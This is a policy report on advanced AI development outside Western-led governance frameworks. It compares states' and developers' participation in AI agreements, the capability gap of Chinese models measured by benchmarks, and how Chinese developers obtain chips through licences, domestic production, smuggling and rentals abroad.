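# Advanced AI development outside Western-led governance, and what it means for international limits

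## What does it mean to develop AI outside Western-led frameworks?

A small number of companies and state-backed laboratories, most of them in the United States and China, build the world's most advanced AI. Since 2023, governments have responded with laws, a treaty, voluntary codes, testing institutes and summit declarations. The United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and their partners initiated most of these, so this report calls the whole group, both binding and voluntary, "Western-led frameworks". Many developers and several states are outside some of these frameworks, and a few are outside nearly all of them. This matters for any proposed international limit, meaning an agreement between states to cap, pause or forbid some AI development, because states that stay out could keep building what the others had given up.

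### The technical terms

In November 2023, 28 countries and the EU agreed on a working definition of "frontier" AI at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, uses the term for highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. Which models qualify therefore changes as AI improves. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but no longer is.

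Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model, and it comes mostly from specialised chips. Analysts measure a training run in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Because chips differ in speed, analysts also count them in H100-equivalents, named after a data-centre chip made by the American company Nvidia. One H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. A developer that had 10,000 H100s and got 40 per cent of that speed in practice would perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second and finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days.

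A compute threshold is a number of training FLOP above which a rule applies. The best-known one is in EU law, which presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries "systemic risk" and places extra duties on its provider.

Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train it. Openly released models can therefore exceed the European threshold.

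### The frameworks and whom they bind

The EU's AI Act is the only framework here that already places legal duties on developers of general-purpose models. It applies to any provider that puts such models on the European market, wherever it is based. All of these providers must supply documentation and have a copyright policy, and the few with the most advanced models must also manage systemic risks. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the code that accompanies the Act as a voluntary tool. Companies that sign it can show compliance by following it, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than other methods would give them. The law firm Paul, Weiss, in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* (2025), stresses that the code creates no binding obligations of its own.

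Euronews counted about 26 companies among the first to sign (Kroet, 2025). By September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 names, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and France's Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and must show in other ways that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Neither Meta nor any of the well-known Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, is on the list.

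In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened for signature what it describes as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. Parties must assess risks, give affected people a way to complain, and ensure that AI activities respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For private companies, they can either apply the treaty's provisions directly or reach the same ends by other measures. The treaty is not yet in force because it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, shows 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU in May 2026. The United States signed on the first day but has not ratified.

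The Hiroshima process is named after the 2023 summit of the G7, a group of rich democracies that includes the United States but not China, Russia, India, the UAE or Saudi Arabia. The process produced guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The network of national AI safety institutes is also voluntary. The institutes are government bodies that test models and compare methods, and they have no power over one another's companies. The network's founding members in November 2024 were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US.

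Companies themselves signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK government announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They pledged to publish safety frameworks and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the pledge, lists the sixteen original signatories, including China's Zhipu and two organisations from Abu Dhabi, the company G42 and the state-backed Technology Innovation Institute. MLex (2025) reported that four more companies joined in February 2025: Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and China's MiniMax and 01.ai. The law firm Freshfields thought it particularly significant that both Chinese and American companies had signed, given how differently the two countries regulate technology.

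Military AI has a series of its own, the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or REAIM, which the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023. None of its documents is legally binding, and support has shrunk:

- In The Hague in 2023, 57 states agreed on a call to action. According to Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, they included every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia.
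- In Seoul in 2024, South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024) counted 61 states behind a "blueprint for action". The United States was one of them. China, as Lee reported in *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*, was not, and the organisers had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine, according to DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use*.
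- In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present signed on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The list in Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45. Neither the United States nor China is on it, a first for a REAIM document, as RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, pointed out.

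The last group consists of declarations from the general AI summits. The 2023 Bletchley declaration was about safety, and its signatories warned of the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. By the Paris summit in February 2025, the emphasis had moved to access, sustainability and open AI. India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026, so its declaration is Western-led only in the sense that it continues a series the British began. It drew by far the widest support but contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026).

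### Who has joined what

The table shows where six states stand. Its state entries come from lists by the UK government for Bletchley, the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) for Paris, India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) for New Delhi, the Dutch government's Treaty Database for the convention, and the Government of the Netherlands (2023) and Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs for the two REAIM texts. The last column counts companies and institutes by home country because states could not sign the Seoul commitments.

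| State | Bletchley 2023 | Paris 2025 | New Delhi 2026 | Council of Europe convention | REAIM 2023 | REAIM 2026 | Developers in the Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | No | Yes | Signed, not ratified | Yes | No | 11 |
| China | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | 3 |
| Russia | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | 0 |
| India | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | 0 |
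| UAE | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | 2 |
| Saudi Arabia | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No | 0 |

These entries do not divide Western countries from non-Western ones. China signed in Paris, where the United States and the United Kingdom did not, as The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported. India and the UAE have identical records on the texts for states, closer to China's record than to that of the United States. Russia comes closest to being outside these frameworks altogether, but it endorsed the New Delhi text, as did Iran, Israel, Cuba and Ukraine.

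The Biden administration backed Bletchley, the convention and the first two REAIM documents. Since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the United States has declined the Paris statement and the third REAIM text, refusing more of these documents than China has in the same period. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, stated this policy at the UN Security Council in September 2025, saying that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert central control and global governance over AI.

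Washington may have endorsed the New Delhi declaration because it commits signatories to less than the Paris statement did. The Paris signatories reaffirmed a commitment to start a Global Dialogue on AI governance and a scientific panel under the United Nations, and they named market concentration as something to avoid. The New Delhi text includes neither point. It refers to "respecting national sovereignty" and describes almost every initiative it mentions as "voluntary". This explanation is an inference from the two documents, not one that American officials gave, but it fits the policy Kratsios described, under which the administration will sign a statement of aims but won't commit to a process that might lead to rules.

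The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply according to where a model is sold, regardless of where its developer is based. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* describes the rules as aimed at models "placed on the European market", so an American and a Chinese company that sell the same kind of model in Europe have the same duties. Neither has any duties under the Act for a model it keeps out of Europe.

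### Three ways of being outside

It follows that "outside" can mean at least three things, and people who use the word often do not specify which.

The simplest case is a state that never joined. Russia is absent from Bletchley and Paris, and Saudi Arabia from Paris. But a state may be absent without having refused to join. Only Council of Europe members, the EU and the non-member states that helped draft the convention could sign it at this stage. China, India, the UAE and Saudi Arabia took no part in the drafting, and the Council had expelled Russia in 2022. We therefore can't infer from a "No" in that column whether those five governments would have signed if asked.

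In other cases the developer never signed, whatever its government did. China endorsed all three general summit declarations, but DeepSeek and Alibaba have signed neither the Seoul commitments nor the EU code. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.ai signed the Seoul commitments, although their government had no part in them. Meta, an American company, signed the Seoul commitments but not the EU code. The effect of not signing depends on whether a law backs the agreement. The AI Act applies to a company whether or not it signs the code, but a company that does not sign has to prove compliance by other means, without the lighter paperwork that the European Commission offers signatories. A company gives up nothing by staying out of the Seoul commitments, since no law backs them.

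A developer can also sign a voluntary rule and then not follow it. The Seoul signatories were to publish their safety frameworks before the Paris summit, but no regulator checks whether they did, and a company that published nothing would risk embarrassment but not a fine. A model from a signer that ignores the rule is no safer for the signature, and a non-signer that tests carefully may have a safer one. Much commentary counts signatures, perhaps because it is easy, but the count is a poor measure of how developers behave.

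All three still involve rules. Chinese developers are subject to Chinese law, and states outside Western-led frameworks take part in UN bodies and in China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization. China also takes part in a dialogue with the United States.

### Why being outside is different from breaking a limit

None of these frameworks limits how capable a model may be. A provider that crosses the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP must assess and reduce risks, and may then train a model ten times larger on the same terms. Under the convention, authorities may ban or suspend certain uses of AI. The treaty does not cover national defence, and it covers research and development only where testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Parties also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. REAIM (2026) opens by recognising that responsible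 military AI "can and should contribute to international peace and security", then sets out principles on human responsibility, testing and training.

The Seoul commitments come closest to an international limit, because a company that kept to them could have to stop. But each company sets its own threshold and judges for itself whether it has reached it. Governments at the same summit stated only an ambition to develop proposals on severe risks for discussion before the next summit, to be held in France, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The Paris statement that followed includes praise for the earlier summits and their voluntary commitments, but no limit.

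In treaty language, a state that has not joined an agreement is a non-party, and the agreement does not bind it. For an international limit on AI, a holdout is a non-party that can build the AI the agreement restricts. Many states are non-parties today, but none are holdouts because no such restriction exists. A Chinese or American laboratory that trains a frontier model without having signed anything in Seoul or Brussels is therefore not breaking any international limit.

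The membership record is weak evidence of how states would treat a real limit. China gave up nothing by signing in Paris, and neither did Russia by signing in New Delhi. The American refusals are stronger evidence because the United States said it objected to global governance itself, though it took the opposite view of several of these texts under its previous president.

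## Who is building advanced AI outside these frameworks, and how close are they to the frontier?

Chinese companies were the only developers outside the United States near the frontier in late 2026. Several other states fund their own large models, but most rely on American chips and none has come close to the leaders.

### The Chinese developers

The main Chinese developers are all start-ups or large technology companies, not government laboratories. They compete for the same customers, and their number is growing. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, noted in November 2025 that more and more Chinese companies were reaching the domestic frontier. The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* describes three big companies from other parts of the technology industry entering the field. NDTV Profit, citing Nikkei Asia, reported 16 Chinese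 model releases in a single month of 2026.

| Developer | Ownership | Recent model | Are the weights open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Founder, plus outside investors since June 2026 | V4.1 Flash | Yes |
| Alibaba | Listed in New York and Hong Kong | Qwen4-Max Preview | No, though many earlier Qwen models are |
| Moonshot | Private start-up | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Yes |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Listed in Hong Kong | GLM-5.4 | Yes for GLM-5.2 |
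| MiniMax | Listed in Hong Kong | H3 (video) | Yes for several text models |
| Xiaomi | Listed in Hong Kong | MiMo series | Yes |
| ByteDance | Private | Seedance 2.5 (video) | Mostly not |
| Tencent | Listed in Hong Kong | Hy4 | Yes for the August preview |
| Huawei | Owned by its employees, it says | Pangu series | Some |

DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund run by its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and took no outside money for years. According to OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식*, it then raised more than 50 billion yuan in June 2026 and about 100 billion in October, and the largest share will go to its own data centres. Tencent backed the October round, according to Peng's *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (2026).

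Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, reached a valuation of about $50 billion this autumn. It released Kimi K3 in July and later published the weights under its own licence, as TechInformed reported. Tsinghua University researchers founded Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, in 2019, and its 2025 revenue was $105 million, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). In late November, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model of 750 billion parameters. Its next flagship, with about 3 trillion parameters, is behind schedule, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

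Readers can no longer safely assume that a Chinese model is open. In August, Alibaba said it would publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, a first for its top line. Three months later it launched Qwen4-Max Preview by subscription only, with no parameter count, no benchmark scores and no plan to open it, according to OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*. Tencent, by contrast, published the preview of Hy4 under a permissive licence and promised the final weights too. MiniMax and ByteDance put much of their effort into video, and both announced new video models on the same day in July, according to Liu's *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements* (2026). Huawei matters more for the chips it supplies to the others than for its Pangu models.

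The companies' ties to the state vary. A state-backed fund has held 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary since 2021, with a board seat. Funds belonging to several Chinese cities invested in Zhipu before it listed. The US Commerce Department has put both Huawei and Zhipu on its trade blacklist, and in January 2025 the Pentagon named Tencent a Chinese military company, which Tencent called a mistake. We can't infer from these ties how closely officials follow a particular training run. But all nine companies have their headquarters in China, so a single government could order all of them to stop. The number of developers would therefore complicate inspections under an international limit more than it would complicate negotiations.

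### How large is the gap?

Estimates published in 2026 run from almost nothing to nine months. Most of the difference comes from what the analysts compared.

| Measure | Published | Chinese or open models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, nine benchmarks | May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months behind |
| Epoch AI's index | May | Best open models since January | 4 months behind on average |
| CAISI, overall | July | GLM-5.2 | Similar to a model 6 months older |
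| CAISI, cyber | July | GLM-5.2 | Similar to a model 4 months older |
| UK AI Security Institute, cyber | July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months behind |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, from LiveBench | October | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Score 3 per cent lower |
| Artificial Analysis index | November | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 47 points against 65 |

Analysts usually estimate how many months a model is behind the frontier by finding the first leading model that scored at least as high and counting the time between the two releases. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) does this with the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, already had 60. A model can therefore be only a few months behind and still score far below the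 leader if the leader has just made a big jump.

CAISI (2026) applied a more elaborate version of the same idea to DeepSeek V4 Pro, using item response theory, a method from school testing, with models as the students and benchmark tasks as the exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). CAISI fitted these values to 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to each of five subject areas, then scaled the results so that every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The fit implies that GPT-5.5 would have about a 93 per cent chance of solving a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time.

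DeepSeek's own published results put V4 Pro level with models only two months older. DeepSeek and CAISI used different tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91. On PortBench, a private programming test that CAISI built, they scored 44 and 60, and on a non-public set of abstract puzzles they scored 46 and 63. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, and they choose which results to publish. CAISI's figures also deserve some suspicion, because it is part of a government that competes with China. But its estimate is more credible than DeepSeek's, because it fixed its set of benchmarks in advance and reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA result to rule out a faulty set-up.

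Epoch AI measured the gap between open and closed models from any country. Since January 2026 the best open models have been four months behind on its Capabilities Index, or 8 points, which is about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points. Chinese companies made most of the leading open models, so people quote the figure as the gap between China and the United States. But it leaves out closed Chinese models such as Qwen4-Max, and an American open model could narrow it without any Chinese progress. The gap also varies with the subject of the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test on photographs of half-assembled furniture, in which open models trailed by about seven months.

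*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the gap on cyber tasks at 4 to 7 months, down from AISI's 2025 range of 6 to 10 months for open models. On 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did as well as the best models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one released five months before it. Another test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older, but V4 Pro did worse than a model seven months older that had not led the field. The 4-to-7-month range therefore somewhat understates how far DeepSeek is behind.

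People who quote AISI's figure tend to leave out its two warnings. The tests covered only cyber skills, so the results don't support conclusions about other abilities. The results also could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps that two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. The next test suggested that a strong new release might not. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. On 41 tasks in writing attack code, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the leading American models did so on an average of 20. Kimi K3 did finish the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, which only a few closed models had done before.

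The smallest gap in the table comes from LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles. *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the Chinese deficit at 3 per cent in October, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4, but only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. A percentage of a score can't be converted into months, and scores bunch together when most leading models can already answer most of the questions.

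Tools can also close a gap between models. OhmyNews compared V4.1 Flash with Claude Opus 5 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Without tools, DeepSeek's model scored 36.8 and Claude scored 56.3. When both could search the web and run code, DeepSeek's model scored 63.9 and Claude scored 63.6. The scores with tools may be more relevant to someone who wants an office task done, but the scores without tools are probably more relevant to a limit on frontier development, since they are closer to measuring what the model itself has learned.

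Timing explains much of the remaining difference between estimates. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 fell from third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July to ninth by mid-September, without any change to the model. By late November, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, had 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. These scores cannot be compared with June's because Artificial Analysis had since changed its method. Tom's Hardware also cites an Epoch estimate of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, and suggests that the gap could reach nine months. The nine-month figure is partly a forecast about American restrictions, which the next section covers.

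On tests that developers could not easily prepare for, the best Chinese models were four to eight months behind the frontier in mid-2026. The gap has probably grown since. Zhipu has missed its release date for GLM-5.5, and a person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027.

### A lag in months is not a lag in compute

A developer's lag behind the frontier can mean the number of months since the leaders first had its present ability, or the difference in size between its training runs and theirs. Epoch's estimates show that a developer can be close by one measure and far behind by the other.

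Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, was roughly half a year behind the leaders in ability. It scored 148 on Epoch's index, while OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150 less than six months earlier and xAI's Grok 4 had scored 147 in July 2025. Kimi K2.5 was trained with much less compute, about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. GPT-5 used an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, or 11 times as much, and Grok 4 used perhaps 86 times as much as Kimi K2.5. Epoch labels both American figures speculative, so these ratios are rough. Kimi K2.5 also used less than a third of the compute used to train GPT-4, which came out nearly three years before it, in March 2023.

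If the largest training runs grew fourfold each year, an 11-fold compute deficit would put a developer about 21 months behind. Followers need less compute than the leaders did because they start from newer methods and from what the leaders have published or sold, including their models' outputs.

A limit set at the EU's compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP would not have covered Kimi K2.5, even though its score was close to GPT-5's. If the leading developers stopped, Chinese developers would probably need longer than the measured lag to overtake them, because they have kept up partly by following and would then have to make further advances on their own, with fewer chips.

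Compute also limits how many people can use a finished model. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it lacked the capacity to serve them, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. DeepSeek capped free use in November for the same reason. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that a shortage of advanced chips and memory is holding China back, and that its abundant electricity can't make up for it. She adds that talent still flows mainly to the United States: of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025.

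### The second tier

Countries without a frontier developer can still get useful AI. A United Nations scientific panel said in November that they can buy existing systems, adapt open-weight models or train their own, according to Xinhua's *综述丨模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026). Most second-tier countries do some of each.

**Russia** is politically the most independent of these states, but it is among the weakest in hardware. Sber, a bank in which the government holds a bare majority, trains the GigaChat models and in November 2025 published the weights of a version with about 700 billion parameters. The search company Yandex develops YandexGPT. Sanctions have kept both companies from legally buying advanced American chips since 2022. According to Xinhua, Vladimir Putin said on 26 November 2026 that Russia must update its national strategy to gain a leading position in AI, and that more support for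 Russia's own models was a priority. Parameter count is a poor measure of quality, and Russian models have not ranked among the leaders in the comparisons above.

**The United Arab Emirates** has trained large models for longer than most. In 2023, the state-backed Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B, trained on 3.5 trillion tokens (fragments of text) using chips rented from Amazon. Its training took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a fifth of GPT-4's total, by the common rule of thumb of multiplying parameters by tokens by six. MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, built its 2025 reasoning model K2 Think on an open model from Alibaba. G42 has taken a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft and is building a very large data centre campus in Abu Dhabi, where OpenAI is to be a main user. Although the UAE is formally outside several Western-led frameworks, its compute falls under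 an American arrangement.

Saudi Arabia is in a similar position but has less experience. Its sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, a company set up in May 2025 that develops the Arabic-language ALLaM models and buys chips from Nvidia and AMD. The US government decides how many advanced chips both Gulf states may import.

**India** subsidises compute for local developers and chose the start-up Sarvam AI in 2025 to build a national model. In February 2026 Sarvam presented models of 30 and 105 billion parameters, which it said it had trained from scratch. They are mid-sized by current standards and run on imported chips.

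**South Korea** has the broadest industrial base of the group. In August 2025 its government selected five teams, including LG, SK Telecom and Naver, to train national models from scratch. It later dropped Naver after a dispute over the company's use of a Chinese component. Samsung and SK Hynix make much of the world's specialised AI memory. But it would be misleading to call South Korea an outsider, because it is an American ally, belongs to the network of safety institutes and depends on Nvidia for processors.

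Very little is known about AI development in **Iran and North Korea**. Iran presented a prototype of a national AI platform in March 2025, led by Sharif University of Technology, and North Korean scientists publish some academic work on machine learning. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft shut down accounts that they linked to hackers from both countries, but this is evidence of using models, not of building them. Neither state has shown a large general-purpose model that outsiders could test. Both are so secretive that the lack of public evidence proves little, but a frontier training run needs tens of thousands of scarce chips, and there is no public sign that either country has them.

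### Who could defeat a limit?

Suppose an agreement froze AI at the frontier of late 2026. The states that could break through it, from the most to the least able, would be:

1. **The United States**, which could do so at once because its companies hold the frontier. Any list of potential holdouts that begins with China leaves out the most capable one.
2. **China**, alone but with a delay. It has several competent developers and its own chip designers, and Alibaba says that it is already training its next Qwen model on chips of its own, as Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* reported. But a person familiar with Moonshot said that computing capacity available in China could not replace what the company rents abroad. A year or more to pass a frozen frontier is a reasonable guess, with a wide margin of error.
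3. **The UAE, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and India**, only with help. The Gulf states have money and will host many chips, while South Korea has engineers and memory factories. All four would need American processors, and China has few to spare.
4. **Russia**, probably not within several years. Its most plausible supplier is China, which is itself short of advanced chips.
5. **Iran and North Korea**, not within several years on any public evidence.

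The order depends on how low the limit is. If an agreement capped training at 10^24 FLOP, the UAE would already have exceeded it in 2023 with Falcon 180B, and the list of potential holdouts would be much longer.

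## Where do they get their chips and know-how?

Chinese developers get computing power by buying American chips under licence, buying Chinese chips, acquiring smuggled chips, or renting chips in other countries. Nobody outside China knows the total. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates it at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The world had more than 15 million in January, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

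ChinaTalk got this figure by counting chips. A second ChinaTalk author got the same number by estimating how much computing Chinese users and developers need, but the match is weaker evidence than it looks because the second estimate depends on a guess about how much of China's stock is working at any moment. The author started from a minimum of 558,000 H100-equivalents and divided by a guessed share of 20 per cent. Using 10 or 30 per cent, both within the range the author considered, would have given 5.6 million or 1.9 million.

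| Channel | Estimated volume | Period |
|---|---|---|
| American chips under licence | Nearly 900,000 chips approved, an unknown number delivered | By November 2026 |
| Huawei's Ascend 910C | 300,000 to 600,000 chips | 2026 |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) | To the end of 2025 |
| Chips rented abroad | A quarter of China's total, or about 700,000 H100-equivalents | 2026 |

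The figures for licences and rentals come from ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), which cites the Institute for Progress, a think tank, for the rental share. The 700,000 figure is that share of ChinaTalk's total. The Huawei figure comes from ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, and the smuggling figure comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The rows don't add up to a total because their units and periods differ and the table leaves out older chips that China bought legally.

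### Licensed chips

From October 2022, companies needed a US licence to ship the most advanced AI chips to China, and the government refused applications by default. In December 2025, President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200, which calculates as fast as an H100 but has more memory, to approved Chinese buyers. The following month the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, began to decide such applications case by case. Its conditions include independent checks and protecting supply for American customers, according to Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China*. The US government takes 25 per cent of the revenue. Blackwell chips, Nvidia's newer generation, remain banned.

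If Nvidia delivered all the approved chips and they were all H200s, China's stock would grow by about a third. But companies have still ordered few, and the main reason seems to be Chinese policy. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reported that Beijing discourages companies from buying American AI chips because it wants them to buy Huawei's, although it made exceptions in 2026 for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Companies that could rent Blackwell chips in Malaysia also had less reason to pay extra for an older model.

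### Chinese chips

Huawei designs the Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's processors, and the Shanghai company SMIC manufactures them. SMIC can't buy the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, because only the Dutch company ASML makes them and the Netherlands does not let it sell them to China. SMIC is therefore stuck at the 7-nanometre generation, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Even if Huawei made two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, an assumption the think tank considers very generous, it would produce only 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in the first year and 2 per cent in the second.

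ChinaTalk estimates that Huawei's entire AI line totals roughly a million chips. Huawei's flagship, the 910C, is slightly worse for training than Nvidia's H20, which Nvidia deliberately weakened for the Chinese market. Much of Huawei's production depends on a stockpile of unpackaged processors that TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, made before the controls tightened.

Memory is a second bottleneck. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor, to supply data fast enough to keep them from sitting idle. Two South Korean companies and an American company make nearly all of it, and the United States banned its sale to China in December 2024. The Chinese memory maker CXMT is trying to produce its own. Until it can do so in volume, Huawei won't be able to turn every extra processor from SMIC into a finished AI chip.

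Chinese developers have mostly trained their models on American hardware. Of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025, only two used Chinese chips for training, according to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026). Alibaba says it is training its next Qwen model on its own chips, which would be an important exception if true.

### Smuggled chips

Court cases give the most detailed evidence of smuggling, but they cover only a small part of it. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, and two other men. Prosecutors say an intermediary bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that the men diverted at least $510 million of them to China in a few weeks of spring 2025. Diario TI warns against confusing the two numbers, as many reports have. Prosecutors also say the men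 showed inspectors replica servers to hide where the real ones had gone. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, according to Fortune (2026).

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap of more than $3 billion is consistent with smuggling, but mismatched customs data can have other causes.

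Epoch AI combined indictments and press investigations and found evidence for nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is more than twice as high because Epoch assumes much smuggling goes undetected. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts this into 1.5 to 2.1 million chips by dividing by each chip's rated power. If SemiAnalysis's figure also includes power for cooling and the rest of the server, the number of chips would be lower. Epoch's estimate is more useful because its range and assumptions are public.

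The best-known suspect is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centres in Malaysia. It bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years and denies diverting any to China, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). ChinaTechNews reports that Megaspeed facilitated at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia shipments. Megaspeed rents computing power to Chinese companies from chips that stay in Malaysia, so neither figure measures smuggling.

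The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* reported that the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. Singapore and Malaysia have also made inquiries. The allegation remains unproven, but it became a political crisis in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later.

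### Rented chips

Developers can train AI on rented chips. In October 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but it did not say whether this included renting. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips. Data centres there sold computing time to Chinese companies that could not legally have bought the chips.

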